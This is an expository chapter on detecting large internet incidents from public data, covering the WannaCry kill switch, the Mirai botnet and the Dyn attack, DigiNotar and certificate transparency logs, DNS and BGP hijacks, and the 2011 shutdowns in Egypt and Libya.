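In 2017 a sinkhole accidentally stopped the outbreak of WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. According to the timeline in *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the outbreak began at 07:44 UTC on 12 May and stopped at 15:03, when Marcus Hutchins registered a domain name he had found in the worm's code. Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, worked for the security company Kryptos Logic. He wanted to collect data about the infections, according to the company's *WannaCry* (2017). Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register domain names found in malware so routinely that somebody was bound to register this one.

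Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to connect to this domain and shut down if the connection succeeded. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) suggests that this was a clumsy defence against analysts. Some test environments answer every request, even for names that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered name would indicate that an analyst was running the program. After Hutchins registered the name, it answered everywhere. Unlike Conficker, WannaCry didn't require a signature from whoever answered.

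A month later Kryptos Logic told the US Congress that the domain had stopped more than 60 million infection attempts, which it estimated could have affected at least 10 to 15 million systems. The first number is a count of connections, but the second is an inference, and the company later acknowledged that changing addresses affect its figures for infected systems. The largest burst came on 8 and 9 June, when the company recorded about 275,000 attempts at one hospital on the US east coast, and the hospital very likely still didn't know about them.

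The protection also depended on one domain staying reachable. Attackers soon tried to take it offline with a DDoS attack. The security site DShield advised administrators not to block the domain, as they normally would a malicious one, because blocking it would disable the protection. Infected machines went on spreading the worm for years. The security company Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts in August 2019 alone, although almost all the variants still in circulation could no longer encrypt files.

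### From the sinkhole to the customer

Hutchins sent the addresses from his sinkhole to the FBI and Shadowserver so that they could notify the victims (Darknet, 2017). Such a notification goes through several organizations. When a sinkhole logs a connection from a home in Germany, for example, public routing data show which provider announces the address. Shadowserver includes the address in its next daily report to that provider if the provider has signed up. It also reports the address to the national CERT, which can pass it on to a provider that has not signed up.

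The provider then has to find out which customer was using the address at 14:05, because another customer may have it by the time the report arrives. If many customers share the address, the provider also needs the port number of the connection. Only the provider has the records that link this information to a customer. It can then write to the customer or cut off their internet access until the machine is clean, but somebody in the household still has to find the infected computer and remove the worm.

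Several countries set up national centres to help clean up infected machines. Germany's, which the internet industry association eco launched in 2010, notified customers through their providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues used the Conficker logs to test whether such centres sped up the clean-up. In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year, and countries with centres did not do significantly better than the others (p = 0.54). Six years after the defenders had neutralised the botnet, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

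One group had only a handful of countries, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Eco's staff also said that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers had started their own programmes, infections fell faster in providers' networks than elsewhere. But participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the Conficker data, so the warnings probably reached providers but went no further. Providers may have seen little reason to pay to clean up a botnet that nobody controlled. Asghari and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because 15 per cent of the addresses in the sinkhole of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's.

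### Trust, labels and money

A list of infected machines would also be useful to criminals, who could break into them again. The Conficker group stored its data at Georgia Tech, which companies accepted as neutral, and controlled who could use the data. The group's mailing list was less secure. By late March 2009 it had at least 300 subscribers, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

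FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of CERTs and company security teams that exists partly to build this kind of trust in advance. It also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may share information. Red information is only for the people addressed. Recipients may share amber information with anyone in their organisation or its clients who needs to know it, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. They may share green information with the wider security community and clear information with anyone. The labels have no legal force, so they work only as long as recipients respect them.

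Machine-readable formats make the exchange faster, because a CERT can load thousands of addresses into its systems without anyone retyping them. STIX is a standard format for describing, for example, a malicious address, the malware behind it and when somebody observed it. TAXII is a protocol for sending these descriptions between organisations, and MISP is a free platform where groups store and share them.

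These channels depend on a few funders and on political goodwill. In early 2020 Cisco, Shadowserver's main backer and the host of its servers, withdrew its support, and the nonprofit had until late May to move its data centre. The security company Trend Micro was among the sponsors that helped replace the lost support. Shadowserver has since drawn on a wider group of sponsors and on government grants, including British ones. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. That closed a formal channel to responders in Russia, which in 2009 had been among the three countries with the most Conficker infections.

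In March 2025, the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut its funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments of attacks. It ended its funding agreement with the centre's operator on 30 September. The next day, a law that shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about attacks lapsed for six weeks. The centre now charges membership fees, so towns and school districts have to pay for warnings they used to get free.

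## Mirai and the attack on Dyn, 2016

Mirai, a botnet that spread from August 2016, consisted mostly of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Owners of Windows computers infected with Conficker could at least run a removal tool, but these devices gave their owners little sign that anything was wrong. Mirai's operators used it for some of the largest DDoS attacks recorded until then. One hit the DNS company Dyn and kept many users from reaching Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

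*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) examined Mirai from several vantage points, combining telescope data with internet-wide scans, honeypots, malware samples, DNS records, intercepted attack commands and the logs of companies that had dealt with the attacks.

### From scan to attack

Mirai's author later published the source code, so researchers could describe its cycle in detail:

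1. An infected device sends connection requests to random IPv4 addresses, on the ports for Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a device remotely. It skips a built-in list of addresses, such as those of the US Department of Defense.
2. If a device answers, the bot tries ten pairs of usernames and passwords, which it picks at random from a list of 62. Many of them are factory settings.
3. When a login works, the bot sends the device's address and password to a report server.
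4. A separate program, the loader, logs in to the device, finds out what system it runs, and installs the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new bot hides its traces, shuts down competing malware and starts scanning. Meanwhile it waits for the command and control server to name a target, which it then floods with traffic.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the password stayed the same, so the next bot to probe the device could infect it again.

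### Several kinds of data on one botnet

Antonakakis and colleagues measured the botnet's size and growth using Merit's telescope, which then had 4.7 million addresses. They recognised Mirai by a fingerprint in its probes, a sequence number equal to the target's address. Ordinary software chooses this number at random, so a match happens by chance once in 4.3 billion packets. The telescope received 370 billion packets in seven months, which should have produced about 86 matches, but the researchers found 116.2 billion. An alarm based on this fingerprint would almost never have been wrong. Before Mirai appeared, the researchers had seen only three addresses send such packets, and one of those belonged to Team Cymru, a security organisation that scans regularly.

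The matching packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but devices that change addresses inflate such totals, as they did for Conficker. The team therefore counted the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. They included a source only if it seemed to send at least five probes a second across the whole internet, and dropped it after 20 minutes of silence. By the telescope formula, a bot scanning at that minimum rate would hit Merit's addresses about every three minutes, so 20 minutes of silence is good evidence that it had stopped scanning.

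The resulting curve begins on 1 August 2016, when a single address at DataWagon, a US hosting company, scanned the internet from 01:42 to 03:59 UTC. The botnet emerged at 04:37. In the first minute 834 devices were scanning, and Mirai had infected 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The sudden start suggests that the two-hour scan had found the first victims in advance. The counts imply that infections doubled every two to three minutes at the beginning and about every eight hours, on average, after that, so the paper's doubling time of 75 minutes cannot describe the whole day.

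In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

| Source | Start of data | What it contributed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit's telescope | 18 July 2016 | Beginning, growth and size | Types of device; the operators' intentions |
| Censys scans | 19 July | Device type or maker for 31.5 per cent of the responses from infected addresses, mainly cameras, video recorders and routers | Services that Mirai had shut down |
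| Samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files | 24 May | 594 versions of the program, some from before the source release | Anything that nobody uploaded |
| Honeypots run by the team and by Akamai | November | 434 more samples | The period before the Dyn attack |
| Active and passive DNS | 1 August | 33 groups of controllers with no shared infrastructure | Lookups outside one US provider, in the passive data |
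| Akamai's imitation bot | 27 September | 15,194 attacks with their targets | The first attacks on Krebs and OVH |
| Address lists from Akamai, Google and Dyn | 21 September | A link between attack traffic and scanning devices | All but three attacks |

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, took samples of Mirai apart to learn how bots communicate with their controllers. It then wrote an imitation bot, a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received.

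The sources were most useful in sequence. A sample from a honeypot contained the name of its controller, and DNS records linked that name to those of other controllers that probably belonged to the same group. The imitation bot recorded whom those controllers attacked, and the victims' logs could confirm that the attacking devices were the ones scanning Merit's telescope. Together, the sources let the team assign the attacks on the journalist Brian Krebs and the hosting company OVH to one group of controllers and the attack on Dyn to another, which no single source would have allowed. The team also found that 47 of the 484 controllers were themselves targets of Mirai attacks, which revealed rivalry between operators.

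Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that DNS data could also give early warning, because someone looked up names from each group long before the group's first attack. For one large group, the first lookup was on 1 August and the first attack was on 26 October. But the DNS records begin on 1 August, so that date may only reflect when the data start. Also, at least 17 per cent of Mirai's domain names had belonged to someone else and expired before the attackers registered them, so some of the early lookups may have come from people looking for the old sites.

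### From the first samples to the guilty pleas

The first people to identify Mirai found it on infected machines. From 4 August, system administrators sent copies to a group of malware researchers, according to MalwareMustDie's *Linux/Mirai, how old ELF malcode is recycled* (2016). Public reports followed from 31 August. On 5 September, *Linux/Mirai ELF, when malware is recycled could be still dangerous* (Paganini, 2016) reported that many antivirus products still missed it because samples were hard to obtain. Doctor Web (2016), a Russian antivirus company, dated the malware to May, months before the first scan at Merit.

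In September the evidence came from the victims. OVH, a French company, reported attacks of more than one terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The paper's timeline shows them starting on 18 September, while SANS Internet Storm Center's *The era of big DDOS?* dates the attack to 20 September. That evening, US time, a flood of 623 gigabits per second hit Krebs's website. Akamai, which protected the site, told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that it had never mitigated a larger attack. If all the infected devices took part, each needed to send only two or three megabits per second. Another attack followed on 22 September, and the site was offline for nearly four days.

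Much of this traffic made real connections to the web server, so the senders could not have forged their addresses. As the SANS analysts expected, the victim's logs therefore revealed the devices. Of the 12,847 attacking addresses that Akamai supplied, 96.4 per cent had also been scanning with Mirai's fingerprint, though reassigned addresses may have inflated the overlap somewhat. Some requests included the nickname of a co-owner of vDOS, a service that sold DDoS attacks. Krebs had recently written about its takedown, and in KrebsOnSecurity (2016) he considered retaliation a likely but not certain motive.

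On 30 September, Mirai's author, using the name Anna-Senpai, published its source code on Hackforums, an online forum. Merit's researchers found the fingerprint in this code. The release also let others build their own botnets, and competing versions soon appeared.

The first of these later attacks to make headlines hit Dyn on 21 October. Ten days later, another group of controllers began attacking Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia. Some reports claimed that this had cut most of the country off from the internet. Akamai's imitation bot recorded orders for 616 attacks on the company but not their effects, so the researchers could not say whether Liberia had lost its connection.

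In November, telemetry could in principle have identified a new version of Mirai at once. On 26 November, Merit's telescope began to receive probes with the known fingerprint on a port that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. The new version exploited a flaw in that management system, pushed infections to their peak and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The paper does not say whether anyone was watching the telescope's data at the time or whether the company first learned of the problem from its customers. Deutsche Telekom could update the routers remotely, and infections soon declined. Police arrested a suspect in February 2017. Cloudflare's retrospective misleadingly connects the figure of 600,000 infections with the September attacks, which came before the peak.

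Krebs identified Mirai's authors mainly through people who knew them. According to C4ISRNET's *Researcher IDs author of massive Mirai botnet code* (2017), sources who followed criminal forums said Josiah White was the main author of code from earlier attacks. White worked for ProTraf, which sold DDoS protection. Krebs then noticed that the programming skills on the LinkedIn page of ProTraf's president, Paras Jha, closely matched those on Anna-Senpai's forum profile. Security Affairs' *Which is the real identity of the Mirai Author Anna-Senpai?* reports that a former co-worker told Krebs that Jha had admitted responsibility for Mirai. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) published both men's names on 18 January.

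Jha and White's guilty pleas, in a case in Alaska, became public in December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* describes the case. Prosecutors may have had their own network evidence, but the published measurements had led only to servers and domain names, not to a person.

### What failed at Dyn

Dyn answered DNS queries on behalf of other companies. To find the address of twitter.com, a user's resolver had to query one of Twitter's designated DNS servers, several of which belonged to Dyn. The flood kept Dyn's servers from answering, so the resolver returned an error even if Twitter's website was running normally. Kallitsis and Radhakrishnan (2017), in *A View on the IoT-enabled DDoS Attacks Against Dyn*, found such errors for Twitter, PayPal, GitHub, Spotify and others in the logs of Merit's resolvers.

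The attack began shortly after 11:00 UTC (7:00 a.m. Eastern time). *Dyn Statement on 10/21/2016 DDoS Attack*, by Dyn's chief strategy officer, York (2016), described a first wave that lasted about two hours and mainly affected users on the US East Coast. A second, more global wave began just before noon Eastern time. Dyn said it had restored service by about 1:00 p.m. (17:00 UTC) and that a third attempt had no effect on customers.

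Other records suggest that the second wave lasted longer than Dyn stated. At Merit, failed lookups jumped at about 18:00 UTC and stayed high until about 21:00. The imitation bot had recorded 23 commands to attack Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most of the first 21 were for 25-second bursts, but the last two were for floods of one hour and five hours. If the five-hour flood started at 16:55, it would have continued until almost 22:00, which fits Merit's logs better than Dyn's statement.

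Routing data alone would have revealed little. *A quick look at the attack on Dyn* (Candela, 2016) reported that most of Dyn's routes stayed stable in RIPE NCC's records. One address block containing some of Dyn's name servers disappeared from 15:58 to 17:00 UTC. RIPE's probes were more informative, as some of them stopped getting answers from Dyn's servers around noon UTC, and the problem grew worse at 16:00. They covered the first wave only partly, because users had set up most of the measurements after it began. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, already had its own instruments in place and found that about 75 per cent of them got no answer from Dyn at the height of the attack.

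Early estimates of the attack's size were far too high. Dyn first reported tens of millions of addresses associated with Mirai, but by the following week it put the number of attacking devices at up to 100,000, according to The Register's *How many Internet of S**t devices knocked out Dyn?* (2016). Dyn attributed the difference to a "retry storm". Resolvers resend queries that go unanswered, so the outage itself caused a flood of legitimate queries from millions of addresses. AFP's *Maybe 100,000 hijacked devices used in cyber attack* (2016) quotes the company on this mixture of attack and legitimate traffic.

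Dyn later gave the researchers a list of 107,464 attacking addresses, 71 per cent of which had scanned Merit's telescope with Mirai's fingerprint. This confirms that Mirai was involved, but the overlap is much lower than for the attacks on Krebs. Antonakakis and colleagues think other machines may have taken part. The list may also have included some resolvers that were only retrying queries.

Dyn said it could not verify that the attack reached 1.2 terabits per second, according to Threatpost. It would say only that one type of attack traffic had reached 40 to 50 times the normal volume. Even so, *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, a 2019 academic study by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, states the 1.2 terabit figure as fact.

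Some people suspected a foreign government. The security expert Bruce Schneier had recently warned that somebody was probing the internet's infrastructure, but in *DDoS Attacks against Dyn* (Schneier on Security, 2016) he guessed that China was not responsible and that the attack was more likely related to those on Krebs. The attacks did share the same malware, although the controllers belonged to a different group. SecurityWeek reported Krebs's observation that the attack began hours after a Dyn researcher gave a talk about DDoS attacks, which made it look like revenge.

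Antonakakis and colleagues concluded in 2017 from the attack commands that the attacker was probably targeting gaming services and had disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. All the addresses under attack at Dyn were connected to PlayStation's name servers, and later commands targeted Dyn and PlayStation together. Between the attacks on Dyn, the same controllers attacked Xbox Live and companies that host game servers.

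A criminal case later supported them. In December 2020, someone who had been a juvenile in 2016 pleaded guilty to taking part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. The group wanted to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period, according to court documents reported by The Lebanon Voice, a New Hampshire newspaper. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Minor Behind 2016 PlayStation DDoS Attacks*. The botnet had grown by guessing passwords, although Dyn had called the attack "sophisticated".

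### What observers could have known in August

Merit's telescope recorded Mirai on its first day, 48 days before the attack on OVH and 60 days before its source code was released. Malware researchers understood enough to warn about it publicly by 31 August, more than two weeks before the OVH attack. Its growth was also visible without the fingerprint, because its scans soon equalled all other Telnet scanning at the telescope combined. But Mirai made headlines only in mid-September, when the attacks showed what its operators could do with it.

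A network telescope cannot show whether a botnet will be used to attack anyone. Hajime, a botnet from the same period as Mirai, also scanned random addresses and tried default passwords. It grew to about 95,000 active devices but had not attacked anyone by the time Herwig and colleagues studied it. Someone who had raised the alarm over both botnets in their first weeks would have been right about the infections but wrong about the danger from Hajime.

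An earlier alarm could still have been useful, because defenders had weeks to act, compared with minutes for Slammer. On 21 September ten networks contained 44.3 per cent of the infected devices, so warning their operators could have covered almost half the botnet. The largest, Telefónica Colombia, had lost 98.5 per cent of its bots by the end of February. Antonakakis and colleagues take such declines as a sign that some operators intervened, but do not know how. However, many providers that were warned about Conficker infections apparently did little.

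The fingerprint has also become a less complete detector. In *Revisiting Mirai*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ali (2024) still calls Mirai a major source of scanning but notes that later variants do not share all of its characteristics. A count based on the sequence number misses every variant whose author has changed that line of code.

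## Forged certificates and hijacked routes: detection from public logs

An attacker who wants to intercept e-mail typically has to direct the victims to the wrong server, for example by changing a DNS record or announcing a false route. The attacker usually also wants a certificate that makes this server look genuine. Each of these steps can leave a trace in certificate transparency logs, passive DNS data or the archives of BGP route collectors, all of which outsiders can consult. The certificate logs were created largely because of an attack in 2011, when no such record existed.

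### DigiNotar and the user in Iran

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report on the breach by the security company Fox-IT, dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011 and the first forged certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar discovered forgeries on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the forgeries it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticizes DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

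DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every site under Google's main domain. From 4 August, someone used it on a large scale to pose as Google to people in Iran. Many browsers checked with the issuing authority that a certificate was still valid before accepting it, and DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 addresses. About 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran. The standard called for a "good" response even for serial numbers the server had no record of.

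The evidence was therefore in DigiNotar's own logs for 25 days. An alarm on traffic volume might well have missed it, since these requests made up only about 2 per cent of the 27 million requests that Fox-IT examined. Comparing the serial numbers with DigiNotar's records would have worked much better. Fox-IT's list of unknown serial numbers that the server had reported as good has only nine entries.

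The warning came instead from Chrome, to which Google had added an extra check for certificates of its own sites. Chrome therefore rejected the forgery although DigiNotar's signature on it was genuine. On 28 August an Iranian user posted the warning on a Gmail help forum under the name "Alibo". The user suspected the government or the internet provider (Claburn, 2011, *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*). A day later the German government's CERT notified its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and the company revoked the certificate that evening. Fox-IT also found a forged certificate for Yahoo's login page, which Chrome's check for Google sites would not have caught.

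Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that issued the certificates, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a missing entry did not show that no certificate had been issued. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the breach prompted the creation of certificate transparency, which keeps the record of issued certificates outside the certificate authority.

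### Why nobody can quietly edit a certificate log

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies how such a log works. The log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Changing one character of a certificate changes its hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second certificate with the same hash.

1. The certificate authority submits a certificate to the log and gets back a signed timestamp, which is evidence that it did so. Many browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from at least two logs.
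2. The log calculates a hash of each certificate.
3. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. The whole structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. It signs the root and publishes it.

Suppose a log contains seven certificates. Certificates 1 and 2 together produce hash A, 3 and 4 produce B, and 5 and 6 produce C. In the next round, A and B produce D, while C and the hash of certificate 7 produce E. The root is the hash of D and E.

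To prove that certificate 4 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three values: the hash of certificate 3, A and E. Anyone can then hash certificate 4, combine that hash with the hash of certificate 3 to get B, combine B with A to get D, and combine D with E. If the result equals the published root, the log contains the certificate. Each additional value doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about 30 values, or less than a kilobyte with the usual 32-byte hashes.

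A similar calculation shows that the operator has only added certificates to the log. An observer who saved the root when the log had four certificates already has D. The operator supplies E, and the observer checks that D and E produce the new root. If the operator had deleted or altered any of the first four certificates, the check would fail.

A dishonest operator could still show different people different versions of the log, so Laurie and colleagues say that users have to trust each log to some extent. A log also doesn't stop an authority from issuing a forged certificate. The owner of a domain name has to check the new entries for certificates nobody ordered. If logging had been compulsory in 2011, Google could have discovered the forged certificate on 10 July, 50 days before DigiNotar revoked it, but only by checking the log.

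### The government domains, 2018–2019

By 2018 the logs were in wide use, and attackers stealing passwords from Middle Eastern governments left traces in them. Cisco's research group Talos described the campaign on 27 November 2018 and called it DNSpionage. The attackers stole logins for accounts that could change DNS records, pointed the names of mail servers at machines they controlled, and collected the passwords sent there.

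The attackers also obtained genuine certificates for these names. A certificate authority typically tests whether an applicant controls a domain, for instance by asking for a particular DNS record, which the attackers could create. The authority had followed its normal procedure, and CISA's *Mitigate DNS Infrastructure Tampering* points out that users saw no warning. An extra check like Chrome's might have helped, but few sites had one.

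In January 2019 CrowdStrike published the internet addresses that the attackers had used. Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2019) looked up each address in two passive DNS services, Farsight Security and SecurityTrails, to find domain names that had pointed to it. He then checked where each name had pointed before and searched crt.sh, a free website for searching certificate logs, for certificates issued at about the time of the change. He identified more than 50 companies and government agencies whose DNS records the attackers had changed in the last months of 2018, including Egypt's foreign ministry and Jordan's intelligence service.

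One address belonged to a German hosting company. Farsight had seen only seven names point to it. One was a name server of the Lebanese provider IDM, which had pointed to the same Lebanese address since early 2014 and switched to the German one on 18 December 2018. Two others belonged to Netnod, a Swedish company that runs one of the 13 root name servers at the top of the DNS. Netnod had already stated publicly that it was a victim, and confirmed this to Krebs. Investigators used passive DNS in a similar way after the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020.

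The method depended on CrowdStrike's list. Domain owners often move their names to foreign hosting companies, so a change of address alone is weak evidence of hijacking. In *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking*, Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues (2022) tried to find victims from the data themselves by combining passive DNS, certificate logs and internet-wide scans. They found government agencies named in earlier reports and others that nobody had known about, but they were searching old data. The records were also less useful for identifying attackers than victims. When a reader objected that the article contained no evidence against Iran, Krebs referred to CrowdStrike's work and to material he had not published.

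Even organisations that monitored their own DNS records missed the changes. Packet Clearing House (PCH), a nonprofit that runs DNS servers for many countries, suffered four attacks between 13 December and 2 January. Each time, the attackers collected passwords for about an hour and then restored the original records. An hour was enough because phones fetch new mail automatically. None of the three commercial monitoring services that PCH paid for detected the attacks, even afterwards.

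Some such services check only once a day. Krebs on Security does not report how often PCH's three services checked, but a daily check at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of falling within a given hour. If all three checked daily at independent random times and each of the four attacks lasted an hour, they would have missed every attack with a probability of (23/24)^12, or 60 per cent. PCH now checks its records several times an hour. Its staff had noticed a brief e-mail outage during the attack of 2 January, but nobody thought it worth reporting.

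CISA (2019) responded to the campaign on 22 January with its first emergency directive. Civilian federal agencies had ten business days to do three things:

- check that their public DNS records led to the intended places;
- change the passwords of all accounts that could alter those records;
- require a second proof of identity, besides the password, for those accounts.

CISA would also begin sending each agency the new certificates logged for its domains, and the agency had to look for any it had not requested. The directive did not ask agencies to search for past hijackings, so if attackers had already restored an agency's records, the agency would have passed the first check. The certificate would still have been in the logs, but CISA's reports came weekly, long after a one-hour attack had ended.

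### Amazon's name servers, April 2018

The DNSpionage group changed DNS records at their source. A few months earlier, other attackers had diverted the route to the servers that held Amazon's records, without changing the records themselves. Shortly after 11:00 UTC on 24 April 2018, the network of eNet, a provider in Ohio, began announcing five 256-address blocks that belonged to Amazon, which used them to answer DNS queries for its customers.

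Amazon announced these addresses as parts of larger blocks. Routers choose the most specific route they know, so networks that accepted eNet's announcements sent their queries toward eNet instead of Amazon. A false name server then sent people trying to reach MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, to a copy on a server in Russia. The diversion lasted about two hours, and the thieves took cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000.

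BGP collectors record each announcement's address block, time, and path, which lists the networks the announcement has passed through. The last network on the path is the origin, the one that claims to hold the addresses. For the five blocks, the collectors recorded eNet as the origin. These records would not show whether someone at eNet was involved or an intruder had used its equipment.

A monitor can compare such announcements with a list of the networks that normally originate each block, and raise an alarm when a known block appears with a new origin. This test alone would have missed the Amazon case, because Amazon's larger blocks still had the right origin. The monitor also has to raise an alarm when a different network announces a smaller block inside a known one.

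Many changes like these are innocent. Companies sell or lease addresses, change providers, or let two networks announce the same block in case one fails. A company under a DDoS attack may ask a protection service to announce its addresses so that the service can filter the traffic. To an outsider, this can look exactly like a hijack, because a small block suddenly appears at another network for a few hours.

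Suppose one in 10,000 of the 1.1 million IPv4 blocks in the routing table changes its origin in one day for a harmless reason, and there is also one real hijack. The monitor would produce 111 alarms, only one of them correct, which is a precision of less than 1 per cent. Amazon, which owned the addresses that eNet announced, could do far better with the same data because it knew it had not asked eNet to announce them.

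Address owners can publish which network may originate their blocks in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records. Other networks can then automatically reject announcements with the wrong origin. Cloudflare thinks the growing use of this check makes far-reaching hijacks harder. An attacker can get around the check by adding the rightful network to the end of the path, which also evades monitors that look only at origins.

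The attackers had no valid certificate for MyEtherWallet and used a self-signed one. Browsers displayed a warning, and the victims clicked past it. Certificate logs did not help detect the attack because they accept only certificates that chain back to a recognised authority.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The thieves could have avoided that warning by combining the false route with a valid certificate. A post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) raised concern about this combination when certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 came to light in September 2025. The address belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, and devices that send it encrypted DNS queries use its certificate to check that they have reached Cloudflare.

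Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission, the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had made an error when entering the addresses. The certificates support the claim of testing, since they name a fictional company, TEST D.D., and domains such as test.hr. Fina had revoked five of them within 33 minutes, so someone there was evidently handling them, but it went on issuing more.

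All twelve certificates were in the public logs. A post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received reports through its programme for security flaws on 2 and 3 September and misjudged both. It responded on 3 September to a message on a public mailing list. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* credits the researcher Youfu Zhang, who reported three certificates to a Mozilla list that day. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 UTC, more than 18 months after the first certificate had appeared, and had found nine certificates by 12:23.

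The danger was limited because Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default. Microsoft did, and it told Cloudflare the same evening that it was blocking the certificates. Cloudflare searched old BGP announcements and found no hijack of the address. But an attacker already positioned between a user and Cloudflare would have left no trace in those announcements, and Cloudflare could not verify Fina's assurance that it had destroyed the private keys.

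Cloudflare runs certificate logs and warns its customers about unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these: its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses instead of domain names, it had not filtered the alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand. Because of the noise, it had not switched on alerts for all of its domains. It also called the discovery lucky, since most DNS software, unlike browsers, accepts unlogged certificates. On 26 September Cloudflare announced a public dashboard for certificate data.

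Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, set up a honeypot and found that scanners used the logs to pick targets only minutes after a certificate was issued. A scanner needs only a new name, but a defender has to know whether the certificate should exist, and a log entry doesn't tell them that or make anyone responsible for checking. AI agents' public posts on a German wiki in 2026 also went unread for months. CISA warned in 2019 that a central office in a large organisation may have no idea whether a certificate is legitimate. It strongly recommended giving the task to the teams that run each service and automating as much of it as possible.

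## Shutdowns and closed national networks: Egypt, Iran, Russia and China

The collectors that recorded the false routes to Amazon's name servers also record when routes disappear. On the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, nearly all of Egypt's routes disappeared. Other governments have since cut off their populations while leaving the routes in place, and a few run national networks whose internal traffic outsiders can hardly observe even when there is no shutdown.

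### Egypt and Libya, 2011

Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, reconstructed the Egyptian shutdown from data already available to academics. They listed Egypt's addresses and looked up the routes covering them. At 20:00 UTC the collectors still had routes to 2,928 Egyptian address blocks. Routes to 236 of these blocks disappeared over the next two hours, and routes to about 2,500 more disappeared in the 20 minutes after 22:12. By 23:30 only 176 blocks still had routes.

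Traffic from Egypt to CAIDA's telescope fell sharply at 22:32. Most of it apparently came from computers infected with Conficker, and some continued throughout the shutdown. Withdrawing a network's routes stops others from sending packets to it, but the network may still be able to send packets out, and Conficker needed no instructions to keep probing random addresses. Another botnet began a coordinated scan of the internet on 31 January, but its infected machines in Egypt joined in only after the country had reconnected, probably because the order to scan could not reach them earlier.

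Active probing contributed the least, because one of the two projects that supplied the measurements needed about three days to test every block and the other kept no exact times. The probes did show that a few Egyptian machines still answered, all in blocks whose routes had survived. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, kept its 83 routes until the evening of 31 January, when they disappeared almost simultaneously. Routes began to return at 09:29 UTC on 2 February, and more than 2,500 were back within half an hour.

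Libya had three outages in the following weeks, and the routing data were misleading. During the second, on 19 February, the routes disappeared at about 21:58 UTC and came back an hour later, but traffic to the telescope stayed near zero until the next morning. In the third, from 3 March, every route stayed up while the traffic collapsed. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that Libya had switched to packet filtering, in which routers remain connected but discard most of what they receive. They also found a gap of about an hour and a half in the telescope traffic a few hours before the first outage, which they interpreted as a test of the filtering.

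### How IODA computes an alarm

IODA, which has operated since 2016, automates this combination of routes, telescope traffic and probing. Each signal has its own alarm, which compares the current count with the median of a preceding period. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact rules.

- For routes, IODA counts the country's visible blocks of 256 addresses. A block counts as visible if at least half of the networks that share a full view of the routes can reach it. The alarm goes off below 99 per cent of the median for the previous 24 hours.
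- For pings, IODA tests about 4.2 million such blocks worldwide and counts those that seem to be up. The alarm goes off below 80 per cent of the median for the previous seven days.
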